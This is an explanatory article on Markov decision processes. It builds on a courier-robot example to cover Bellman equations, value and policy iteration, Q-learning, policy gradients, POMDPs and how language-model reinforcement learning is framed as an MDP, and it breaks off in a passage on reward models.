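# Markov decision processes in reinforcement learning and in AI alignment analysis

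## What a Markov decision process is

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of making a series of decisions, where each choice affects both the immediate payoff and the situation the next choice is made in, and the outcomes depend partly on chance. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a numerical reward for each move. Most problems in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more reward, are formulated as MDPs. The system that makes the choices is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment.

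AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have adopted the MDP model and its vocabulary. Some of their arguments about power-seeking and shutdown concern agents in MDPs. Others start from expected utility theory, which assigns a utility to each outcome and does not use rewards. An agent that maximizes a sum of rewards also maximizes a utility, but, importantly, one defined on whole sequences of events.

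### Origins in operations research

The model came out of operations research, the mathematics of running factories and businesses. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, analysed a recurrence that arises when a firm must decide when to inspect and replace the parts of an ageing machine. Ronald Howard found the same structure in the catalogue mailings of the retailer Sears, Roebuck. His model had about 50 states, one transition per season, and a reward equal to the profit from the transition minus the cost of the catalogues. The best mailing policy balanced immediate profit against the effect on later states. Howard (2002), in *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes*, recalled a predicted gain of a few percent, or several million dollars a year. The Sears work also led him to develop policy iteration, still a standard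 way to solve an MDP. He did not know of Bellman's ideas on the subject at the time. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the formalism later. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, trace the earliest use they know of to a 1969 paper by Andreae. Chris Watkins's 1989 treatment became the common one.

### States, actions, transitions and rewards

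A courier robot with one parcel illustrates all the parts of a Markov decision process. The robot starts in the state Depot, where it can choose the action "Garden" or "Path". "Garden" takes it across a flower bed to the state Garden, with a reward of −4 for the flowers it tramples. "Path" takes it to the state Path with reward 0. From Garden, delivery always succeeds. From Path, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5; if it fails, the robot stays at Path with reward 0 and tries again. A successful delivery earns +10 and takes the robot to Delivered, a terminal state, where the run ends.

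| State s | Action a | Next state s′ | Probability p(s′ \| s, a) | Reward r(s, a, s′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | garden | Garden | 1 | −4 |
| Depot | path | Path | 1 | 0 |
| Garden | deliver | Delivered | 1 | +10 |
| Path | deliver | Delivered | 0.5 | +10 |
| Path | deliver | Path | 0.5 | 0 |
| Delivered | (any) | Delivered | 1 | 0 |

The last row is a convention. If a terminal state leads only to itself and gives zero reward, the same formulas cover both runs that end and runs that go on forever.

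Each row describes a transition from state s to state s′ after the agent takes action a. For each state and action, the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) sum to 1, as in the two Path rows. The reward r(s, a, s′) depends only on the latest transition, which makes it a Markov reward. Many texts instead use r(s, a), the average reward over possible next states, which for an attempt at Path is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Both forms give the same expected total reward, but the averaged form assigns the same reward to successful and failed attempts. Without the reward column, the table describes a controlled Markov process, which specifies how the environment behaves but not which actions would be good.

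The definition places very few limits on what a state or an action can be. Sutton and Barto's examples of actions range from setting the voltages on a robot arm's motors to deciding whether to go to graduate school. Time steps can be any successive stages of a decision, however long they last.

Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's control. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, so a robot's own motors and sensors usually count as environment. They also place the computation of reward outside the agent, even if it happens inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. This is an assumption of the model, and a physical robot that can reach the hardware that computes its reward could violate it. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*,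 has the environment send the reward in the definition of an MDP, but describes the general case as an agent that computes rewards internally by comparing its own state with its goal.

### Policy, trajectory and return

At each time step t = 0, 1, 2, … the agent is in a state Sₜ and takes an action Aₜ. One step later it receives the reward Rₜ₊₁ and finds itself in Sₜ₊₁. (Some authors, Murphy among them, write Rₜ for the reward that follows Aₜ. The difference is one of labelling only.)

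A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s. The courier has a choice only at Depot, so the probability that it chooses "garden" there describes its whole policy. Under a broader definition, a policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, and one that depends only on the current state is called memoryless.

A trajectory, which some sources call a history, is the whole sequence of transitions in a run. Its probability is the product of the policy's and the environment's probabilities at each step. If the courier always takes the path, the trajectory in which it fails once and then delivers has probability 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

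The return G is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, where each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ:

G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The courier's discount factor is 0.9. The −4 for the flowers counts in full because it is the first reward, but the +10 for delivery comes later and is always discounted.

| Trajectory | Probability, given the first action | Rewards in order | Return |
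|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 1 | −4, 10 | −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5 |
| Path, first attempt succeeds | 0.5 | 0, 10 | 9 |
| Path, second attempt succeeds | 0.25 | 0, 0, 10 | 8.1 |
| Path, third attempt succeeds | 0.125 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 7.29 |
| Path, n-th attempt succeeds | 0.5ⁿ | n zeros, then 10 | 10 × 0.9ⁿ |

The path gives a higher return than the garden unless the robot needs seven or more attempts, which happens about once in 64 runs. To choose between the routes, the agent needs the average return over all these trajectories. A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state under that policy. The usual tool for computing it is the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of its successors.

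Murphy gives two reasons for the discount factor. The first is that it keeps the return finite when a run has no end. A reward of 1 at every step, for example, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The second is that it puts more weight on early rewards, which encourages the agent to reach its goal sooner. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. We can also read 1 − γ as a hazard rate, the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. The courier then resembles a robot that doesn't discount but has a one-in-ten chance of breaking down for good after each step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, use this equivalence to leave γ out of their definition of an MDP. They let each transition end the run with some probability, which can take the place of discounting.

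### The Markov property

What makes the process "Markov", after the mathematician Andrey Markov, is that the next state depends only on the current state and action:

P(Sₜ₊₁ = s′ | Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, …) = P(Sₜ₊₁ = s′ | Sₜ, Aₜ)

After three failures in a row at Path, the chance of success on the fourth attempt is still exactly 0.5. The earlier failures make no difference because the state has the Markov property, which Sutton and Barto describe as a restriction "not on the decision process, but on the state". A small change to the courier's round shows why. Suppose the customer goes out after three unanswered rings. The chance of delivery from Path is now 0.5 for the first three attempts and 0 after that, so an observer who knows only that the courier is at Path can no longer work out the chance of delivery. If Path is split into four states, for zero, one, two and three failures so far,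 the next state once again depends only on the current one. The customer behaves identically under both descriptions, but only the one with four states for Path has the Markov property.

Bellman had already included relevant history in the state in 1957. The machine in that paper has k possible sources of failure, and the chance that each source causes trouble depends on how many items the machine has produced since someone last examined that source. Bellman's state is the list of those k counts, because knowing only whether the machine is running would not be enough to determine these chances.

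Murphy notes that the Markov assumption loses no generality, because one can in principle expand the state until it contains the whole past. But the number of states grows quickly with the amount of history they record. When the state is the entire history, no state occurs twice in a run, so a learning method that relies on repeated visits has nothing to average. Whoever defines an MDP has to decide which parts of the past to include in the state, and can get this wrong.

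Even a good state description is of limited use to an agent that cannot see the state. For example, a camera image of a door may match many places in a building. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this case: the agent receives observations and must infer the state from them. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that the usual learning algorithms still run on observations instead of states, but perform worse. Stacking several recent observations or adding the memory of a recurrent neural network recovers some of the lost performance by using history to build something closer to a Markov state.

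### Expected utility and the vNM axioms

Expected utility theory begins with a set of outcomes and makes no mention of time. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and the prizes in a lottery may themselves be lotteries. The agent has preferences over lotteries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proposed four conditions that such preferences should meet, now known as the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms:

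- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

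Independence is the least obvious of the four axioms, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it with the example of a coin flip. The agent chooses between L and M and gets its choice if the coin lands tails, but gets N if it lands heads. If the coin has already landed but nobody has looked, the choice matters only if the coin shows tails, so the agent should choose as if N were not a possible outcome.

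The vNM theorem states that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the sum of p(x)u(x) over all outcomes x. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, one can either take utility as basic and use it to determine what the agent should prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive utility from them. The vNM theorem takes the second approach. Its utility function summarizes preferences that the agent already has, and the theorem does not require the agent to store or compute that function. In an MDP, by contrast, the reward function is ordinarily an input that a designer writes down before there is any behaviour to summarize.

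Three of the courier's runs illustrate the derivation, listed here from most to least preferred: path at the first attempt, path at the second attempt, and garden. The best run is assigned utility 1 and the worst utility 0. By continuity, there is some probability p at which the robot is indifferent between the middle run for certain and a lottery that yields the best run with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The utility of the middle run is p. If the robot ranks lotteries by expected return, p solves 9p + 5(1 − p) = 8.1, so p = 0.775.

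Subtracting 5 from each of the returns 9, 8.1 and 5 and dividing by 4 gives the utilities 1, 0.775 and 0, so both sets of numbers encode the same preferences. A vNM utility is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying it by any positive number and adding any constant leaves the preferences unchanged. Its zero point and unit are therefore arbitrary, and only the relative sizes of differences are meaningful.

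That freedom applies to the utility of a complete run but not to single rewards, a point Sutton and Barto leave as an exercise. If we add 2 to every reward the courier receives up to and including delivery, the path run that succeeds at once returns 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8. The run that fails once before succeeding returns 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 12 = 13.52. The courier does better by failing because each extra step brings additional reward. Adding 2 to the total for each run instead would not change their order.

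### Final states and whole trajectories

In the calculation above, each outcome was a complete run, but the axioms apply to any set of outcomes. A process that unfolds over time has two natural choices for this set.

A final-state utility depends only on the state in which a trajectory ends. The courier's garden route always ends in Delivered, and the path does so with probability 1, since the chance of n failures in a row approaches zero as n grows. A robot with a final-state utility over the states in the table is therefore indifferent between the routes, whatever utility it assigns to Delivered. Its utility cannot depend on what happens to the flowers or how long the delivery takes.

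A trajectory utility may depend on the whole trajectory in any way. It can count the flowers and the minutes, or favour deliveries that take an even number of attempts. The return is one trajectory utility, a discounted sum with one term per transition, so Murphy can call maximizing expected reward an instance of the maximum expected utility principle. The return is generally not a final-state utility, even when the only reward comes on arrival. Without the penalty for the flowers, the garden route returns 9 and a path run with one failure returns 8.1, because discounting reduces the return when the delivery takes more steps.

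Both conventions have a long history. According to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, von Neumann and Morgenstern applied preferences to entire plays of a game, whereas people commonly assume that the final state of a turn-based game determines its result. That assumption suits chess but not figure skating, where the judges score the whole performance.

The difference between final-state and trajectory utilities depends on the choice of states. If we split Delivered into "delivered, flowers intact" and "delivered, flowers trampled", a final-state utility can distinguish the routes. If the states also include a count of attempts, it can penalize delay too. If the final state records the entire history, every trajectory utility over finite runs becomes a final-state utility. So the claim that an agent "has a utility function over outcomes" is stronger if outcomes are coarse descriptions of how things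 end up than if they can be whole histories. The vNM axioms are compatible with either reading, so concluding that the robot will take whichever route makes delivery most likely, regardless of the flowers, requires the stronger reading as a separate premise.

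## How rewards are turned into behaviour

The Bellman equation lets the courier compare the garden with the path one step at a time, without averaging over every possible run. Most methods for computing or learning good behaviour in an MDP are based on this equation.

### The Bellman equations

Let Gₜ be the return from time t onward. Everything after the first reward is itself a return, delayed by one step, so

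Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Let V^π(s) be the value of state s under policy π, the expected Gₜ from there. Averaging both sides over the agent's next action and the state that follows gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) ]

The return is a sum, so it splits into the next reward and a remainder, neither of which includes rewards the agent earned earlier. The state has the Markov property and the policy depends only on the current state, so the expected remainder is a function of s′ alone, and V^π(s′) can replace it. If the return is not a sum or the state is not Markov, one number per state is not enough. For example, if the customer leaves after three unanswered rings, the courier's expected return at Path depends on how many times it has already rung. A utility that favours deliveries on even-numbered attempts has the same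 effect, however the customer behaves.

At Path the courier has only one action, and the equation has one unknown:

V(Path) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V(Path) = 5 + 0.45 V(Path)

The solution is 5 / 0.55, or 9.09. Garden is worth 10, because delivery from there is certain. Depot offers a choice, so it helps to give each action its own value. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. For "garden" it is −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5, and for "path" it is 0 + 0.9 × 9.09 = 8.18. A courier that tosses a fair coin at Depot has an expected return of 6.59, the average of the two.

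An optimal policy takes the better action every time. Its value function V∗ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V∗(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV∗(s′) ]

The Bellman optimality equation takes a maximum over actions instead of averaging over the policy's choices. V∗(s′) is the highest expected return the agent can achieve from the next state onward, regardless of how it got there. Bellman called this the principle of optimality.

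So the courier should take the path, and V∗(Depot) is 8.18. This choice depends on the penalty for trampling the flowers. With no penalty, the garden route is worth 9 and is the better one. The two routes are equally good at a penalty of 0.82, so a designer who raised the penalty from 0.5 to 1 would change the robot's behaviour from crossing the flower bed on every round to never crossing it.

### Value iteration and policy iteration

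The optimality equation contains a maximum, so we cannot in general solve it as a set of linear equations. Value iteration turns it into a procedure instead. Start with any guess, such as zero for every state, put the guesses into the right-hand side, and use the results as the next guesses. The courier's first sweeps look like this:

| Sweep | Garden | Path | Depot, by the garden | Depot, by the path |
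|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.25 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.26 | 5 | 6.53 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.72 | 5 | 7.44 |
| Limit | 10 | 9.09 | 5 | 8.18 |

In the second sweep, the garden route briefly has the higher estimate because the estimate for Path is still 5, which covers only one attempt at the door. Row k of the table is also the exact answer for a robot with k steps left before its shift ends, so the robot should trample the flowers with two steps left and go round with three.

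The values converge because each sweep shrinks the errors. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d in any state, the updated sets differ by at most γd, since the old guesses enter the new ones only as an average multiplied by γ, and choosing the best action cannot widen the gap. This makes the update a contraction, which has exactly one fixed point, so the Bellman equation has exactly one solution and the sweeps approach it from any start. For rewards between 0 and 1, Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, bound the error after k sweeps by γᵏ/(1 − γ). A higher γ gives later rewards more weight but raises the number of sweeps this bound requires. An error below 0.1 takes at most 44 sweeps when γ is 0.9 and 688 when γ is 0.99.

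At γ = 1 the argument fails, and something else has to guarantee that runs end. *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* (2026), a paper on the order in which to teach lessons, uses the standard conditions for problems in which the agent incurs costs until it reaches a goal. At least one policy must reach the goal with certainty, and every policy that may fail to reach it must have infinite expected cost from some state. Under these conditions the solution is again unique. The courier problem violates the second condition if γ is 1 and the robot has a "wait" action at Path with reward 0. Waiting forever then incurs no penalty, and the equation becomes V = max(5 + 0.5V, V), which every number from 10 upward satisfies. Even at the correct value of 10, waiting ties with ringing, so a robot that breaks the tie in favour of waiting never delivers. Any negative reward for waiting, however small, makes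 the solution unique again.

Policy iteration, Howard's method from the Sears catalogue work, searches through policies directly, alternating between evaluating the current policy and improving it. Evaluation is comparatively easy because the equation for a fixed policy contains no maximum and is therefore linear, with one unknown per state. The improvement step chooses, in each state, the action with the highest value if the old policy is followed afterwards.

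If the courier starts with "always garden", evaluation gives 5 for Depot and 9.09 for Path, a state this policy never visits. The improvement step compares 5 with 8.18 and switches to the path. After a second evaluation, no switch would improve the policy, so the procedure stops. The switch to the path could not have made things worse. Using the new action once and then returning to the old policy is at least as good as the old policy, so using it twice is at least as good as using it once, and so on. An MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies that pick one action in each state, and every round before the last strictly improves the policy, so policy iteration must finish.

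Both methods require the full table of transitions and rewards. Given the table, linear programming, for instance, can compute an optimal policy in time polynomial in the table's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is also among the hardest of those solvable in polynomial time, so parallel computing is unlikely to speed it up much. In practice the obstacle is the size of the table, since a state with ten features that each have ten possible values already gives ten billion rows.

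### Learning from experience

So far the robot has known that the customer answers half of all rings. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually starts without the transition probabilities and has only the transitions it experiences. One method, Monte Carlo estimation, is to follow a policy many times and average the returns seen after each state. The agent can then update its estimates only at the end of a run, and every chance event along the way adds noise to them. Temporal-difference learning updates after each transition, replacing the full return with the reward just received plus the current estimate of the next state's value.

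Q-learning applies this idea to the action values of the optimal policy. After a transition from s to s′ with action a and reward r, the agent adjusts one entry in its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves toward its target. In this example, the courier's estimates are 6 for taking the path from Depot and 8 for ringing at Path, with η at 0.5. It takes the path and receives 0. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is 1.2 above the old estimate. The new estimate is therefore 6 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 6.6, so the courier has revised its estimate of the route before ringing for the first time. If the first ring then fails, the estimate for ringing drops from 8 to 7.6, and if it succeeds, the estimate rises to 9. The update contains no probabilities because successes and failures enter in the proportions in which they happen.

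Q-learning with one table entry for each state-action pair converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. The sum of the rates must be infinite, so that the estimates can recover from any bad start, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the effect of noise shrinks to zero. A rate of 1/n at the n-th visit to a state-action pair meets both requirements. To keep trying every action, agents commonly act at random a small fraction of the time. This does not change the values Q-learning converges to, because the update uses the value of the best next action whether or not the agent takes it. Q-learning can therefore also learn from old logs or from the behaviour of another policy.

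Large problems need a neural network in place of the table, and the guarantee no longer holds. Murphy describes a "deadly triad" of function approximation, targets built from the learner's own estimates, and data from a policy other than the one under evaluation. Combining all three can make learning diverge, even though each is harmless alone. A standard counterexample has seven states, two actions and a reward of zero everywhere. The correct value is zero in every state, and the approximation can represent that exactly, yet the parameters grow without limit. Practical systems use safeguards to keep learning stable. For example, the deep Q-network that learned Atari games from screen images in 2015 drew its training data from a store of past transitions and altered its targets.

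### Policy gradients

Another family of methods adjusts the policy itself. Let the policy have parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and let J(θ) be its expected return. The policy gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(Aₜ | Sₜ; θ) ]

Each term is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely, multiplied by the return that followed. The formula comes from writing the probability of a trajectory as a product of the policy's and the environment's probabilities, then taking the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so their gradient is zero, and the agent can estimate the gradient from sampled runs without knowing the transition probabilities. Rewards from before an action also drop out, since the action cannot have influenced them. The REINFORCE algorithm takes a step along this estimate after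 every run.

The courier's policy needs only one parameter, θ. The probability of choosing the path is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 at θ = 0. At that point, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for "path" and −0.5 for "garden". A garden run returns 5 and changes θ by −2.5, which makes the garden more likely. A path run that succeeds at once returns 9 and changes θ by +4.5. Because every return is positive, each run makes its own first action more likely, but on average θ moves towards the path by about 0.8 per run.

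Subtracting a baseline from the return removes much of this noise. If the baseline is 6.59, the value of Depot under the coin-tossing policy, a garden run counts as 5 − 6.59 = −1.59 and pushes θ by +0.8, in the right direction. The average push stays the same because a baseline independent of the action cancels out in expectation. Actor–critic methods learn the baseline alongside the policy, usually by temporal-difference learning. Murphy notes that policy gradients provably reach a local optimum for many common kinds of policy and easily handle continuous actions, such as motor voltages. However, their high variance can make them slow.

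The derivation of the gradient does not use the Markov property, so the formula also holds for a policy that acts on incomplete observations or on the whole history. However, a learned value function that treats incomplete observations as states loses its guarantees.

### Why reinforcement learning adopted the model

Much of the appeal of MDPs is that some optimal policy needs no memory. Belomestny and colleagues explain that with discounting, a countable set of states and finitely many actions, there is always an optimal policy that picks one definite action in each state and does not depend on the past. This policy is optimal from every starting state, and no policy that uses the full history can beat it. Other optimal policies may exist, including ones that use memory to break ties, but a search can leave them out.

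The conditions matter because when the number of steps is fixed, the best action can depend on how many remain, as it did for the courier near the end of its shift. Time then has to be part of the state. With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. If an agent can pick any number below 1 and receives that number as its reward, it could always have picked a higher one. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) gives conditions that exclude such cases. They include bounded rewards, closed and bounded action sets (in the simplest setting), and a form of continuity that stops the reward from falling suddenly at a limit. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023) shows that under weaker assumptions, there are still memoryless policies that come as close to the optimum as one likes.

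An agent that knows V∗ can also plan a thousand steps by looking only one step ahead, because V∗(s′) already accounts for all later rewards. This works only if the return is additive and the state is Markov, as the Bellman equation requires, and if the values are accurate. If an agent acts on estimates that are off by at most ε, its worst-case loss is 2γε/(1 − γ), according to Belomestny and colleagues. With an error of 0.1, the loss can reach 1.8 when γ is 0.9 and 19.8 when γ is 0.99, so small errors can matter more over longer horizons.

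Temporal-difference learning also has a statistical advantage, because it uses experience from one trajectory to improve estimates for others. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) illustrates this with a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page, all leading to the same checkout page. Suppose each version gets 1,000 visitors, 5% of them click through to the checkout, and 10% of those buy. Direct estimation judges each version on about five sales, with a typical error of about 45%. Temporal-difference learning multiplies each version's click rate by a purchase rate estimated from all 5,000 checkout visits, which reduces the error to about 14%.

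Cheikhi and Russo compared temporal-difference learning with direct estimation in simulated chains of 120 steps, with five possible states at each step. From 2,000 trajectories, temporal-difference learning estimated state values with about a fifth of the mean squared error of direct estimation. It did up to 100 times better at estimating the difference in value between two starting states, which decisions depend on. When two trajectories meet, temporal-difference learning uses the same estimate of future reward for both, so most of the noise in that estimate cancels out of the comparison.

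The gain depends on different trajectories passing through the same states. It also depends on the Markov property. If a misleading page sends reluctant buyers to checkout, the purchase rate pooled across page versions overstates that page's value, and more data will not correct the bias. Recording the page version in the checkout state would fix this, but then the versions would no longer share a state and the gain would disappear.

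### When the state is hidden

In a POMDP, the current observation is no longer enough to choose the best action. Suppose the courier's customer is at home on 80% of days. On those days, the customer answers each ring with probability 0.5, as before. On other days nobody answers, but the robot sees the same closed door. The robot can also hand the parcel to a neighbour for a reward of 4.

What the robot needs from its history is the probability that the customer is in. It starts at 0.8 and, by Bayes' rule, falls with each unanswered ring to 0.67, 0.5, 0.33, 0.2 and 0.11. A probability distribution of this kind over the hidden states is a belief state. After action a and observation o, the agent updates its belief b to

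b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the symbol ∝ means that the results still need scaling to sum to 1. The belief contains everything in the history that bears on the future, so it has the Markov property even though the observations lack it. Treating beliefs as states therefore turns the POMDP back into an MDP, with its own Bellman equation:

V∗(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V∗(b′) ]

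For the courier, ringing once more and then going to the neighbour has an expected return of 3.6 + 3.2b, where b is the probability that the customer is in. This exceeds 4 when b is above 0.125. The best plan is to ring five times and then give up, which has an expected return of 7.67 from the door. A policy that reacts only to the sight of a closed door can't count rings, so its expected return is at most about 7.27. The equation also captures the value of information. An action that changes only the belief, such as looking through a window, is worth taking if the better decisions that follow gain more than the reward lost by taking the action.

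When an agent can't fully observe its state, a policy without memory can do much worse than one with memory. In a small example from *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a policy with memory reaches the goal with certainty. A memoryless policy that always takes the same action on the same observation reaches it with probability 2/3, and one that randomizes does better but never reaches probability 1. It is less clear whether randomizing helps in general, and *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites experiments with conflicting results. There may also be no single memoryless policy that is best from every hidden state, as *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) points out, so the choice can depend on where the agent is likely to start.

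Belief states restore the theory but make planning much harder to compute. Planning in an ordinary MDP takes on the order of K⁴ operations when the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon are all at most K (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*). In a POMDP, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon. Beliefs form a continuous space, and the size of a grid fine enough to cover it grows exponentially with the number of states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that exact planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. Planning is still NP-hard when the search is restricted to memoryless policies.

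Settling for an approximate answer does not make the problem easier in the worst case. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena et al., 2001) shows that fast algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a near-optimal policy for several versions of the problem, and cannot do so for some. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* reports a 1999 result by Madani and colleagues that, with no limit on the number of steps, whether a good enough policy exists can be undecidable.

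These are worst cases, and informative sensors make the problem easier. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich and colleagues, 2022) gives a faster algorithm for problems in which different beliefs about the state always lead to noticeably different observations. Dobson and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that a decoder can guess the state from the observation and be right with at least some fixed probability, whatever the state is. At least one guess over a short stretch of recent steps is then almost certainly correct. The planner doesn't know which one, but it can track the probabilities. The resulting running time is quasipolynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm can do much better on this class of problems, so planning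 with a hidden state remains slow even with good sensors.

A learning agent has a further difficulty, because updating a belief requires probabilities it does not know. In practice it runs an ordinary algorithm on a summary of its history, such as stacked observations, as if that summary were a Markov state. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, examined how this affects performance. In one of their examples the agent moves along an endless row of cells. In each cell one of two actions earns +1 and leads onward, while the other earns −1 and sends the agent back to the start. Many cells look alike. An agent that remembers its own moves always knows where it is and earns a return of 10. The best fixed rule from current observation to action earns 4.02. Cycling through three such rules in a set order raises that to 7.48, although in an ordinary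 MDP an agent gains nothing by acting differently in the same state merely because time has passed.

Sinha and colleagues proved that Q-learning on such a summary can still converge, but the values it reaches depend on the policy that gathered the data. In an MDP, two agents that explore differently learn the same values as long as both try every action in every state often enough. With a hidden state, they can learn different values, and therefore behave differently, even when the environment and rewards are the same. Recurrent networks often do well despite this. But Murphy observes that they typically do not plan to gather information, since they do not explicitly represent their uncertainty, though such behaviour can emerge when training covers many related tasks.

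## How the training of language models is written as an MDP

A large language model already has the form of a policy. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and it writes an answer by drawing one token after another. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, then usually train it on example answers, and finally use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers write this last stage as an MDP in three ways, which differ mainly in what counts as one action.

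### Three formulations

| | Whole answer | Token by token | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt and the text so far | Everything in the environment, most of it hidden |
| Action | A complete answer | The next token | A message or a tool call |
| Transition | The run ends | The token joins the text, with certainty | The environment changes and returns some output, possibly with an element of chance |
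| Reward | A score for the answer | 0 until the last token, then the same score | Usually a score at the end, sometimes also for partial progress |

The whole-answer version is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. Each choice earns a reward but has no influence on later choices. Because each choice comes with a prompt, the full term is contextual bandit. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls it a degenerate MDP with a single step. There are no later steps to plan for, but the number of possible actions is enormous. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size used by Meta's Llama 3, allows about 10¹⁰² answers of 20 tokens.

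Splitting the answer into tokens does not change the objective. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set the reward to zero until the model produces the token that marks the end of its answer. The reward is then R(x, y), the score for answer y to prompt x. Without discounting, the return is also R(x, y), exactly as in the bandit. The policy gradients match too, because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities:

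log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Nearly all training software sets the discount factor γ to 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). With a lower γ, the return would no longer equal the answer's reward. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer with a reward of 1 would have a return of 0.91 if it had 100 tokens and 0.37 if it had 1,000, so the model would learn to prefer short answers.

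An agent with tools acts on more than its own text. When a coding agent has to fix a bug, the state includes every file and running program on the machine, but the agent observes only what its commands print, so the problem is a POMDP. Zhang and colleagues divide the agent's actions into text, which doesn't change the environment, and structured actions such as a search or a shell command, which can gather information or change the environment. The reward may include credit for partial progress, though *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) uses a single reward at the end for completing the task.

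The policy receives only a transcript. *From Novice to Expert* (2024) defines a POMDP for such an agent, then treats the instructions and all observations and actions so far as the state. This is valid because a full history always has the Markov property. But the transcript is only a record of the environment and may omit most of it. It also stops being a full history once software shortens it. Yang and colleagues describe systems that save space by replacing earlier turns with a summary or erasing intermediate reasoning.

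In multi-turn tasks, each token can still be treated as an action. The agent does not choose the tokens that a tool returns, so training software leaves them out of the update. *Turn-PPO* (2025) also notes that the state grows by one token at a time within a reply but by a whole block when the tool responds, which adds noise to learned value estimates. It therefore estimates advantages turn by turn. In principle, either tokens or turns can serve as actions, since *ArCHer* (2024) constructs a token-level MDP that spans several turns and gives every policy the same value as the turn-level MDP.

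### One training step with a single score

The score usually comes from a reward model or a checker. A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons between pairs of answers. Its training typically uses the formula 1/(1 + e^(−d)) for the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′, where d is the score of y minus the score of y′. Under this formula, people prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. A checker scores an answer by a fixed criterion, such as whether the final number is right or whether a program passes its tests.

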